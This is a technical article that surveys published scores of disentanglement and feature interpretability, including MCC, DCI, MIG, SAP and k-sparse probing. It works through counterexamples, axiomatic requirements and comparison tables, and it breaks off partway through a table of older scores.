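# Axioms and invariance tests for scores of feature interpretability and disentanglement

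## Features, factors and the scores given to them

A neural network turns each input, such as an image or a sentence, into lists of numbers, and interpretability research tries to establish what the individual numbers stand for. Researchers call a representation *disentangled* when each number tracks a single concept that people recognise, such as the colour of an object, and they have devised many scores for how close a network comes to this. The idea goes back at least to 1997, when Yang and Amari measured how far a learned linear map was from a plain reordering of the original signals. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, observe that disentanglement still has no canonical definition, so scores that share the name can measure different things. An axiom for a score is a condition set before computing anything, for example that reordering the numbers must not change the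 score.

### Factors, codes and latents

A program might draw pictures of one object from two settings, its shape (from round to elongated) and its colour (from blue to red). These settings are the *factors* (or ground-truth factors), the variables that generated the data and that a good representation should recover. The program computes an image $x = g(z)$ from the factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, where $d = 2$ here. An *encoder* $f$, usually a trained neural network, takes only the image and returns $m$ numbers, the *codes* $c = f(x) = (c_1, \dots, c_m)$. A *feature* is a property that the representation carries and that people take a code to express, such as "elongated".

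Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, used a larger version of this set-up. They rendered 200,000 small images of a teapot from five factors (two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue) and trained encoders with ten codes each. An ideal encoder would represent each factor in its own code, in any order and at any scale, and leave the other five codes unused.

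Inside a large language model nobody has a list of the factors, and the individual neurons rarely match single concepts. One common hypothesis is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activations, and that the network packs in more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small additional network that tries to find those directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write it in two lines. For an activation vector $a$,

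$$h = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat a$ towards $a$ while keeping most entries of $h$ at zero on any one input. Each entry $h_i$, together with its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is a *latent*: an activation function paired with a direction. To score an SAE, researchers usually let the activations $h_i$ play the part of the codes.

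### Scores with and without known factors

Most published scores compare codes with known factors. They need both $z$ and $c$ for every sample, which in practice means synthetic data or human labels. *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) groups these scores by how they are constructed. For some, the evaluator intervenes by holding one factor fixed and varying the rest, then checks which codes stay constant. Others start from a matrix with one entry, such as a correlation or mutual information, for each pair of factor and code, and reduce it to a single number.

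Other scores need no known factors. For an SAE, the usual ones are the reconstruction error and the average number of latents active at once. Another option is to train the same model twice from different random starting points and measure how well the two sets of codes match. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes using the mean correlation coefficient for this. These scores are easy to compute but hard to interpret. Two training runs can agree on the same blend of shape and colour, and Kim and Mnih point out that codes can be perfectly independent of one another yet carry no information about the data. They still want better scores of this type, because unsupervised learning is most useful when the factors are unknown, and they see scores with known factors as the gold standard for checking them. All the formulas below use known factors.

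### The formulas

**Mean correlation coefficient (MCC).** Compute the correlation between every factor and every code, pair each factor with a different code so that the total absolute correlation is as large as possible, and average over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big|\operatorname{corr}(z_j, c_{\pi(j)})\big|.$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all ways of giving each factor its own code, so MCC is the average absolute correlation under the best one-to-one pairing of factors and codes. Suppose shape correlates at 0.2 with the first code and 0.9 with the second, while colour correlates at −0.8 with the first and 0.3 with the second. Pairing shape with the second code and colour with the first gives $(0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85$, while the other pairing gives 0.25, so MCC is 0.85. Without the matching step, an encoder that returned two independent factors in swapped order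 would get an average correlation of zero.

The Pearson version uses ordinary linear correlation. The Spearman version first replaces every value by its rank, so a code that always rises with its factor still reaches 1, even if the relationship is curved. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) chose Spearman for this reason. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces the use of MCC in this field to Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. MCC has become the default in work on *identifiability*, the theory of when an encoder provably recovers the factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) found 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, two branches of that theory. Of these, 25 relied on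 MCC, 9 on $R^2$ and 2 on DCI.

**Linear $R^2$.** Fit the best linear prediction of each factor from all the codes together, $\hat z_j = w_j^\top c + b_j$, and report the share of variance it accounts for, averaged over factors and preferably on samples kept out of the fitting:

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(z_j - \hat z_j)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(z_j)}\right).$$

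$R^2$ is the fraction of the factors' variation that a linear readout of the whole representation recovers. It doesn't require pairing codes with factors, since any number of codes may contribute to any factor. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC to test the recovery of single factors and $R^2$ to test only the recovery of the space they span.

The SAE literature also uses the names MCC and $R^2$ for different scores. In *SynthSAEBench*, MCC is the average cosine similarity between matched decoder directions and true feature directions, and $R^2$ is the share of variance in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. A reader who knows the value of one version of a score can infer little about the other.

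**The DCI scores.** Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores, *disentanglement*, *completeness* and *informativeness*, which all come from one set of trained predictors. For each factor, train a predictor (a *probe*) that takes the codes as input, and read off how much it relies on each code. With a sparse linear regression (lasso) the importance of a code is the absolute size of its weight; with a random forest, it is how often the trees split on that code. Collect the importances in a matrix $M$, with one row per code and one column per factor, and scale each column to sum to 1. Then, in the notation of Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, slightly adapted,

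$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i\left(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} P_{ij}\log_d P_{ij}\right), \quad P_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{\sum_k M_{ik}}, \quad \rho_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k M_{ik},$$

$$C = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} M_{ij}\log_m M_{ij}\right), \qquad \text{Inf} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(1 - \mathbb{E}[\ell(z_j, \hat z_j)]\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss and $0\log 0$ counts as 0. The bracket in $D$ is one minus the entropy of a row, so disentanglement is high when each code matters for predicting only one factor. Completeness does the same along the columns, and is high when the prediction of each factor uses only one code. Informativeness is high when the probes predict the factors accurately. The weights $\rho_i$ keep codes that no probe uses from affecting $D$.

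In a small example, the shape probe relies on two codes with importances 0.8 and 0.2, and the colour probe relies only on the second code, with importance 1. The first code is used only for shape, so it scores 1. The second code's importances, 0.2 for shape and 1 for colour, become the proportions 1/6 and 5/6 and give a score of 0.35. The codes have weights 0.4 and 0.6, so $D = 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.35 = 0.61$. The completeness scores are 0.28 for shape and 1 for colour, which average to $C = 0.64$.

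Conventions vary between papers. The original 2018 article reports informativeness as a prediction error, so lower is better, and the sign changed only in *DCI-ES*. Joshi and colleagues weight each factor in $C$ by its total importance instead of taking a plain average. With a linear probe and squared error divided by the factor's variance, informativeness is the linear $R^2$ above. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) computes the DCI scores for features that interpretability methods extract.

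**Mutual information gap (MIG).** Mutual information $I(c_i; z_j)$ measures how much knowing a code reduces uncertainty about a factor, whatever the shape of the relation between them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, take the most informative code for each factor, subtract the information in the runner-up, and divide by the entropy $H(z_j)$, the total uncertainty about the factor:

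$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{1}{H(z_j)}\Big(I(c_{i^*(j)}; z_j) - \max_{i \neq i^*(j)} I(c_i; z_j)\Big), \qquad i^*(j) = \arg\max_i I(c_i; z_j).$$

The mutual information gap (MIG) is the difference between the information that the best and second-best codes carry about a factor, divided by the factor's entropy and averaged over all factors. If colour takes four equally likely values, its entropy is 2 bits. When the best code carries 1.5 bits about colour and the next carries 0.5, colour contributes a gap of (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best code's information so that the score falls when factors are mixed, which spreads information about each one over several codes, or when a second code repeats the first. The formula assumes discrete factors. Evaluators usually sort continuous values into bins, and the bin width affects the result.

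**k-sparse probing.** This score comes from language-model interpretability, where the thing to detect is usually a yes-or-no concept $y$, such as whether a text is in French. *SynthSAEBench* lists it among the standard SAE benchmark tasks and credits Gurnee and colleagues' work of 2023. Choose $k$ latents and train a linear classifier that has access to those alone:

$$P_k(y) = \max_{|S| = k}\;\max_{w,\,b}\;\Pr\Big[\mathbf{1}\{w^\top c_S + b > 0\} = y\Big],$$

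where $c_S$ holds the $k$ chosen activations. In one sentence: $P_k$ is how accurately the best $k$ latents, combined linearly, pick out the concept. Trying every subset of thousands of latents is too expensive, so in practice evaluators rank latents singly, for instance by the difference in mean activation with and without the concept, and keep the top $k$. They fit the classifier on one part of the data and report accuracy, or a related measure such as F1, on another. At $k = 1$ the concept has to sit in a single latent. When $k$ reaches $m$ the score has turned into the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe.

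### Four properties of a representation

The formulas are based on four properties that a representation can have separately. Two of them, modularity and compactness, are easily confused. *Modularity* means that each code depends on at most one factor. *Compactness* means that as few codes as possible, ideally one, carry each factor. Common informal definitions of disentanglement differ in which of the two they require. Kim and Mnih require a change in one code to correspond to a change in one factor, which is modularity. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) requires a change in one factor to change one code, which is compactness. DCI disentanglement measures modularity, and DCI completeness measures compactness. MIG also measures compactness, but Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues note in *Measuring Disentanglement* (2022) that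 it does not directly check modularity, since one code can be the best code for two factors.

Compactness is also the most disputed of the four. An angle written as one number jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, whereas its sine and cosine vary smoothly, so it may be better for an encoder to use two codes for one factor. Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that compactness matters less than modularity in many applications.

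*Informativeness* means that the factors can be worked out from the codes by some function, however complicated. *Explicitness* means that a simple function, such as a linear one, is enough. Raw pixels make the difference plain: they determine the shape of the object, but a linear function of them will predict it badly. Eastwood and colleagues measure explicitness by training probes of increasing flexibility and tracking how fast the error falls. The score is 1 when the simplest probe already does as well as any. In their tests on images with seven factors, going from five codes to seven raised informativeness from 0.75 to 0.92 while explicitness slipped from 0.74 to 0.71. (The vocabulary is not settled here either. Carbonneau and colleagues use "explicitness" for what Eastwood and Williams call informativeness.)

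Two further terms describe what happens under a change of coordinates. A score $S$ has *invariance* under a class of transformations if $S(z, t(c)) = S(z, c)$ for every transformation $t$ in the class. A procedure has *equivariance* if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way. Eastwood and Williams illustrate both with a moving object: a good encoder's position code shifts with the object (equivariance), while its code for the kind of object stays the same (invariance). In the DCI calculation, reordering the codes reorders the rows of $M$ in the same way (equivariance) and leaves $D$ unchanged (invariance). Designers sometimes build in invariance deliberately. Kim and Mnih, for example, divide each code by its standard deviation before computing their score, so that rescaling a code has no effect.

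### Why a score needs axioms

Many formulas are available, and the choice among them can change which model a researcher selects. To imitate a researcher tuning a model, Carbonneau and colleagues trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses images into codes and is trained to keep those codes independent, in 36 configurations on each of two image collections. They then ranked the results by each of the published scores. Many pairs of scores agreed only weakly, and some ranked the models in roughly opposite orders, even where both scores were meant to measure the same property.

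The same score can rank models differently depending on the probe used to compute it. Eastwood and Williams compared a plain variational autoencoder (VAE), a β-VAE and InfoGAN on the teapots. With linear probes, InfoGAN had the lowest prediction error (0.23, against 0.35 for the β-VAE and 0.37 for the plain VAE). With random forests the order was reversed, with errors of 0.09 for the plain VAE, 0.10 for the β-VAE and 0.13 for InfoGAN. Both rankings are correct, because the linear probes measured something closer to explicitness and the forests something closer to informativeness.

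For sparse autoencoders (SAEs) too, scores that use known factors can disagree with scores that don't. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Matryoshka SAEs, which are also trained so that subsets of the latents can reconstruct the activation on their own, recovered the true features best. But they did poorly at reconstruction, so someone who had only the reconstruction error, which can be measured without known features, would have rejected them.

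More data would not resolve any of this, since a score of 0.8 does not show whether 0.8 is correct. Agreement between scores is weak evidence too, because scores with similar designs can share a defect. Choosing the score that best predicts success on later tasks is more promising, but it works only for someone who already knows how the features will be used. Eastwood and colleagues report that their explicitness score tracks such success closely, but they also stress that ease of use depends on the kind of predictor applied afterwards.

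In practice, researchers reject a score because it violates a requirement they already hold. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that captured an object's horizontal position, vertical position and size, but not its orientation, and still got 100% on an earlier score by Higgins and colleagues. They called this a failure, but it is one only if leaving out a factor should lower the score. Stating that requirement as an axiom lets others dispute it and check by calculation whether a given formula satisfies it. Such checks require an example small enough to work by hand.

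### The running example

Let shape and colour be two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with a standard normal distribution: mean 0, variance 1, bell-shaped. An encoder returns two codes, which are the factors rotated through an angle $\theta$:

$$c_1 = z_1\cos\theta + z_2\sin\theta, \qquad c_2 = -z_1\sin\theta + z_2\cos\theta.$$

At $\theta = 0$ the codes equal the factors. At 45 degrees each code blends shape and colour in equal parts. At 90 degrees $c_1 = z_2$ and $c_2 = -z_1$, so each code again depends on a single factor, but the order is swapped and one sign is reversed. An object one standard deviation more elongated than average, with average colour, has codes $(1, 0)$ at 0 degrees, about $(0.87, -0.50)$ at 30 degrees and about $(0.71, -0.71)$ at 45 degrees.

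The rotation loses nothing, since turning back by the same angle restores the factors:

$$z_1 = c_1\cos\theta - c_2\sin\theta, \qquad z_2 = c_1\sin\theta + c_2\cos\theta.$$

The rotation also cannot be detected from the distribution of the codes. Each code has variance $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, their covariance is $-\sin\theta\cos\theta + \sin\theta\cos\theta = 0$, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So the codes are two independent standard normal variables at every angle, just as the factors are, and $\theta$ can be found only by comparing the codes with the known factors. Eastwood and Williams describe this as a long-known problem of factor analysis: when rotation leaves the distribution of the factors unchanged, a method that mixes them linearly can recover them only up to a rotation.

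## Stating what the best and worst scores must mean

We need to specify which representations should get the best and worst scores before we can ask how a score behaves when the codes are rotated or stretched. Five lists of such requirements appeared between 2018 and 2022. They overlap a good deal, but they differ on whether one factor may occupy several codes and how much a missing factor should lower the score.

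### Five lists of demands

Eastwood and Williams work back to the score from their ideal encoder, which has one code per factor in any order and at any scale. If there are as many codes as factors, the matrix that takes factors to codes is then *monomial*, meaning that each row and each column has exactly one nonzero entry. The disentanglement score of a single code is 1 when the code matters for one factor only and 0 when it matters equally for all of them, and completeness has matching ends. They also point to the measure that Yang and Amari used in 1997 for a matrix $P$ from factors to codes:

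$$E = \sum_i\Big(\sum_j \frac{|p_{ij}|}{\max_k |p_{ik}|} - 1\Big) + \sum_j\Big(\sum_i \frac{|p_{ij}|}{\max_k |p_{kj}|} - 1\Big).$$

For an invertible $P$, this error is zero exactly when $P$ is monomial. This rules out both a perfect score for a bad representation and an imperfect score for a good one. If the first code is shape plus half of colour and the second is colour alone, the first row and the second column each contribute 0.5, so $E = 1$. The DCI scores are looser than the ideal behind them, because a code equal to the cube of its factor also gets full marks when the probe is a random forest. Eastwood and colleagues later added explicitness and size (the number of codes) to the list.

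Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, arrived independently at nearly the same three criteria and named them modularity, compactness and explicitness. They count only modularity and explicitness as defining properties. One of their reasons for leaving out compactness is the angle that is better written as a sine and a cosine. The other concerns training: a network forced to find the most compact code may get stuck in a poor solution, whereas redundancy leaves many equally good ones. For code $i$, if $z_{j^*}$ is the factor about which it carries the most information, their modularity score amounts to

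$$1 - \frac{\sum_{j \neq j^*} I(c_i; z_j)^2}{(d-1)\, I(c_i; z_{j^*})^2}.$$

With two factors, a code that carries 1 bit about shape and 0.5 bits about colour gets $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. The formula is undefined for a code that carries no information about any factor, since the denominator is then zero. Ridgeway and Mozer also note that a high average does not show that the codes cover every factor. To measure coverage, they use explicitness, which they compute by fitting a logistic regression to each value of each factor and averaging the area under the ROC curve. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, so the bottom of this scale is 0.5, not 0.

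Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, wrote their demands as equations between amounts of information. A code is informative if $I(c_i; x)$, its information about the input, is large. It is fully separable if $I(c_i; c_{\neq i}) = 0$, where $c_{\neq i}$ stands for all the other codes. And it is interpretable with respect to the factor $z_k$ if

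$$I(c_i; z_k) = H(c_i) = H(z_k),$$

which holds when the code determines the factor and the factor determines the code. This is stricter than DCI in one respect. A code could do perfectly on all three DCI scores and still carry, besides colour, something about the input that no listed factor describes, such as the texture of the background. Then $H(c_i)$ exceeds $H(z_k)$ and the equation fails. On images rendered from a complete list of factors the difference disappears.

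Do and Tran also warn against two simple scores. Independence alone should not earn a top score, because pure noise is also independent. A plain average over codes is flawed too, because it depends on the number of idle codes. If good codes count 1 and idle codes 0, five good codes average 0.5 among ten codes and 0.25 among twenty. Besides the equations, they list five requirements. A score should work for supervised and unsupervised models, apply to real data, need no training of its own, give consistent results, and agree with what people see when they inspect the images.

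Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, reduced the requirements for a score to two properties. A score must be high for every representation that has the characteristic it is meant to measure (Property 1) and low for every representation that lacks it (Property 2). These properties do not specify which characteristic a score should measure, so researchers can test each score against the definition its designers had in mind.

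Carbonneau and colleagues want a calibrated score to give its maximum to a perfectly disentangled representation and its minimum to a completely random or fully entangled one. Between these extremes, the score should change linearly with the property it measures. The worst case is a step function, because two models with the same score may then differ greatly. Scores of modularity and compactness should be robust to noise, while a score of explicitness should fall with it, since noise makes the factors harder to recover. Unmeasured factors also count as noise. A score should have few hyperparameters (settings such as the bin width or the regularisation of a probe) and should not be very sensitive to them.

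Only some of these demands are axioms in the mathematical sense, statements that a formula either satisfies or violates. The definitions of the best and worst DCI scores, the equations of Do and Tran, and calibration all qualify. Properties 1 and 2 become axioms once someone replaces "high" and "low" with numbers. Linear response needs an independent scale for how modular a representation is, and that scale is itself in dispute. Tolerance of noise and the properties that Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2026 need a stated kind and amount of noise. The remaining items, such as low computing requirements, few settings and agreement with visual impressions, are practical wishes. They are good reasons to choose one valid score over another, but a score that meets all of them can still measure the wrong thing.

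### Scores that miss their own target

Sepliarskaia and colleagues checked five published scores and concluded that four of them lack both properties. Three of the four are supposed to measure modularity: the β-VAE score of Higgins and colleagues, the FactorVAE score of Kim and Mnih, and DCI disentanglement.

To compute the β-VAE score, an evaluator picks a factor, draws pairs of inputs that agree on it, averages the absolute differences between their codes, and trains a linear classifier to predict the factor from those averages. The score is the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a representation is perfectly modular, meaning that each code tracks a single factor, but its codes cover only two of $K$ factors. The classifier succeeds whenever the chosen factor is one of those two. Otherwise it must guess among the other $K-2$ factors, so its overall accuracy is $2/K + 1/K = 3/K$, as Sepliarskaia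 and colleagues report for their example, or 0.3 with ten factors.

The β-VAE score can also fail in the opposite direction, by being high when no code is modular. In one example with three factors, the first code copies $z_1$ or $z_2$ at random, the second copies $z_2$ or $z_3$, and the third copies $z_1$ or $z_3$. No code is modular, because each depends on two factors. But fixing a factor reduces the variation in two of the codes and not in the other, which makes it easy to identify the fixed factor, and the β-VAE score is 0.9967.

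For the FactorVAE score, the evaluator fixes one factor over a whole batch, finds the code that keeps the smallest share of its usual variance, and lets a majority vote match codes with factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues report the same $3/K$ for the incomplete representation. Their example of a score that is too high has three standard normal factors and the codes

$$\begin{aligned} c_1 &= 0.5z_1 + 0.4z_2 + 0.5z_3,\\ c_2 &= 0.4z_1 + 0.5z_2 + 0.5z_3,\\ c_3 &= 0.4z_1 + 0.4z_2 + 0.6z_3. \end{aligned}$$

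Every code blends all three factors in nearly equal parts, but the score is still 1. Fixing $z_1$ leaves the three codes with 62, 76 and 76 per cent of their variance, fixing $z_2$ leaves 76, 62 and 76 per cent, and fixing $z_3$ leaves 62, 62 and 47 per cent. A different code keeps the least variance when each factor is fixed, so the vote is always right.

The problem in DCI disentanglement comes from the entropy. Sepliarskaia and colleagues consider eleven factors and eleven codes, where each code places 0.8 of its importance on one factor and 0.02 on each of the other ten. The score is 0.60, which they consider too low. With only two factors, the same 0.8 share would give 0.28. Their judgment assumes that such codes count as disentangled. If modularity means that a code depends on only one factor, these codes are not modular, and the objection is to the score's calibration.

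Their example of a DCI score that is too high has two codes, one with importances 1 and 0 for the two factors and one with 0.01 and 0.09. The weighting favours the stronger code so heavily that the total is 0.957, although the second factor is barely represented. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the first example, where the β-VAE score was faulted for falling when factors were missing, since DCI disentanglement is now faulted for not falling. Kim and Mnih wanted missing factors to lower the score, but Eastwood and Williams measure them separately, as informativeness. Anyone who accepts that separation has no reason to object to the 0.957.

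SAP (separated attribute predictability, by Kumar and colleagues) is supposed to measure compactness. For each factor, the evaluator computes the $R^2$ of a linear regression on each code singly and subtracts the second-best value from the best. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be uniform between −1 and 1, with codes $c_1 = z_1^{15}$ and $c_2 = z_2^{15}$. Each factor has exactly one code, but the squared correlation between $z$ and $z^{15}$ is

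$$\frac{(1/17)^2}{(1/3)(1/31)} \approx 0.32,$$

and so is the SAP score. Now let $c_1 = z_1$, $c_2 = z_1^{25} + z_2^{25}$ and $c_3 = z_2$. Each factor moves two codes, but a linear fit hardly registers the powers in $c_2$. Sepliarskaia and colleagues report a SAP score of 0.98 for this case. The exact value for the printed formulas is about 0.90, which is still high enough to make the point. A shorter version of the article, *How Not to Measure Disentanglement*, keeps these examples and the verdicts but leaves out the replacement score that the first version proposed.

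Only MIG passed. It satisfies Property 1 because mutual information does not change when a code is an invertible function of its factor, even a strongly curved one. For Property 2, Sepliarskaia and colleagues argue that when the gap is high, a change in one factor mainly changes one code. This argument is incomplete. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) point out that most scores inspect codes one at a time and so miss a factor that can be read only from two codes together. Their example is the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they agree.

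Applied to MIG, the case takes a few lines. Let shape and colour be independent fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and let the codes be

$$c_1 = \text{shape}, \qquad c_2 = \text{colour}, \qquad c_3 = \text{shape XOR colour}.$$

Knowing only $c_3$ leaves even odds on both shape and colour, so $I(c_3; z_1) = I(c_3; z_2) = 0$. The best code for each factor carries 1 bit of information about it and the second-best carries none, so MIG is 1. But every change of shape changes both $c_1$ and $c_3$, which violates compactness, and $c_2$ and $c_3$ together determine shape. MIG therefore also lacks Property 2.

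Mahon and colleagues detect such cases by knockout. They train a neural network to predict a factor from all the codes, train another without the code that belongs to the factor, and report the drop in accuracy. In the example, accuracy for shape stays at 100 per cent without $c_1$, so the knockout score for shape is 0.

Mahon and colleagues also want a score to rise when a poor representation improves. Take images of blue and yellow squares and circles, and a code that is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random, with equal odds of 0 or 1, for the rest. It predicts colour and shape with 75 per cent accuracy each. Suppose a second code, until now pure noise, starts to encode shape alone with 70 per cent accuracy. The representation is now closer to having one code per factor, but MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13 because the second code has become the second-best predictor of shape.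 Mahon and colleagues calculate that DCI and SAP fall too. Their remedy is to pair every factor with a different code before scoring, as MCC does. This makes compactness part of the definition, which they accept because, they argue, people cannot otherwise interpret single codes. In their experiments, their two scores were also the best predictors of whether a model could recognise new combinations of familiar factors, such as a yellow circle after training on the other three kinds of image.

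### Translating a definition into a score

One counterexample is enough to refute a score, but a score can pass several and still be flawed, as MIG shows. *Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) instead writes the desired property as a logical statement and translates it, symbol by symbol, into a non-negative number that measures how far the statement is from being true.

Let $m$ be the function from factors to codes, which is the generator followed by the encoder. For two factors, modularity says that there exist functions $a$ and $b$ such that, for all $z_1$ and $z_2$,

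$$m(z_1, z_2) = \big(a(z_1),\, b(z_2)\big).$$

They call such an $m$ a *product function*, after an earlier definition of theirs that traced modularity to the mathematical notion of a product. The translation follows a fixed dictionary:

- Equality becomes a distance $d$, which may be any non-negative function that is zero exactly when its two arguments are equal.
- "For all" becomes an aggregator, a way of combining many distances that gives zero only if every one of them is zero. The maximum, the sum, the mean and the mean square qualify. The median does not, since it can be zero while some of the distances are large.
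- "There exists" becomes an infimum, in effect the smallest value that any candidate can reach.
- "And" becomes addition, and "or" becomes the minimum.
- "If A then B" becomes $\max\{b - a, 0\}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers for A and B.

Modularity therefore turns into

$$q(m) = \inf_{a,\,b}\ \operatorname*{agg}_{z_1, z_2}\ d\Big(m(z_1, z_2),\ \big(a(z_1), b(z_2)\big)\Big),$$

the distance from $m$ to the nearest product function. Zhang and Sugiyama work through a case with two binary factors, where $m$ sends $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(1,2)$, $(3,4)$, $(5,6)$ and $(7,8)$. When $z_1 = 0$ the first code is 1 or 3, depending on $z_2$, and the best single value is 2. When $z_1 = 1$ it is 5 or 7, and the best value is 6. The first code therefore misses by 1 everywhere. The second code is 2 or 6 when $z_2 = 0$ and 4 or 8 when $z_2 = 1$, so the best values are 4 and 6 and it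 misses by 2. With the maximum as aggregator, applied to each code separately, the result is $1 + 2 = 3$. Averaging the squared errors gives $1 + 4 = 5$.

We can avoid searching for the best $a$ and $b$, because a function is a product function exactly when each code stays constant while its own factor is fixed and the others vary. This condition uses only "for all". Translating "for all" as a maximum gives the largest spread of each code under those conditions, and here the spreads add up to $2 + 4 = 6$. The three values differ, but each would be zero for the same functions $m$.

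This agreement is an instance of their Theorem 1. Let $q$ be the translation of a statement $p$. If $q(m) = 0$, then $p$ is true of $m$. The converse, that $q(m) = 0$ whenever $p$ is true of $m$, holds if and only if $p$ contains no implication.

Implication is the exception, because no continuous function can match it exactly. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so an exact counterpart would have to be positive when $a = 0$ and $b > 0$, and zero otherwise. If $b$ is fixed at 1 and $a$ shrinks towards 0, the value stays at zero for every positive $a$, then jumps at $a = 0$. Zhang and Sugiyama want continuity so that a network can train on the score by gradient descent, so they use $\max\{b - a, 0\}$ instead. This function is continuous, but it is positive whenever $0 < a < b$, even though the implication is true there.

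They run into this with informativeness, which they define in two logically equivalent ways. One definition is that some function $h$ recovers the factors from the codes. It contains no implication, so its translation is exact, but someone has to search for $h$, which means training a probe. The other definition is that if two settings of the factors produce the same codes, then the settings are the same. Its translation needs no probe:

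$$q(m) = \operatorname*{agg}_{z,\,z'}\ \max\big\{d(z, z') - d(m(z), m(z')),\ 0\big\}.$$

If a single factor $z$ lies between 0 and 1 and its code is $c = 0.01z$, the factor can be recovered perfectly. But the settings 0 and 1 are 1 apart and their codes are only 0.01 apart, a difference of 0.99. This score is zero only for encoders that never bring two points closer together, which is a stronger condition than the one the score was derived from.

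### Ten test functions

Zhang and Sugiyama compared these scores with the older ones using functions from factors to codes that they wrote by hand, without training an encoder. They chose functions that represent typical failures and let each of three factors take the values 0, 0.1, …, 1. The codes are split into three groups, each assigned to one factor in advance. In the list below, semicolons separate the groups, $z$ is the whole vector of factors and $R$ is a random rotation matrix.

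| Function | Codes | Modular | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | two rounds of rotation and exponential, then rescaling | no | yes |
| Rotation | $Rz$ | no | yes |
| Duplicate | $z_1, z_2, z_3;\ z_1, z_2, z_3;\ z_3$ | no | yes |
| Complement | $z_2, z_3;\ z_1, z_3;\ z_1, z_2$ | no | yes |
| Misalignment | $z_2;\ z_3;\ z_1$ | no | yes |
| Redundancy | $z_1, -z_1;\ z_2;\ z_3$ | yes | yes |
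| Contraction | $0.01z_1;\ 0.01z_2;\ 0.01z_3$ | yes | yes |
| Nonlinear | $z_1^2;\ z_2^2;\ z_3^2$ | yes | yes |
| Constant | $0;\ 0;\ 0$ | yes | no |
| Random | random values | no | no |

They converted every translated value $q$ into $e^{-q}$, so a perfect score is 1. The tables below print 1.00 as 1. Five of their scores measure modularity. Radius, MAD (mean absolute deviation) and variance come from the nearest product function, while diameter and MPD (mean pairwise distance) come from constancy. Another five measure informativeness: the maximum, mean absolute and mean squared error of a linear probe (ME, MAE, MSE), and the maximum and mean contraction, which use the formula without a probe.

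| Function | Diameter | MPD | Radius | MAD | Variance | Max. contr. | Mean contr. | ME | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Rotation | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicate | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complement | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
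| Misalignment | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundancy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nonlinear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Random | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

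The older scores gave the following values on the same functions.

| Function | β-VAE | FactorVAE | MIG | DCI disent. | DCI compl. | DCI inform. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Rotation | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Duplicate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 1 |
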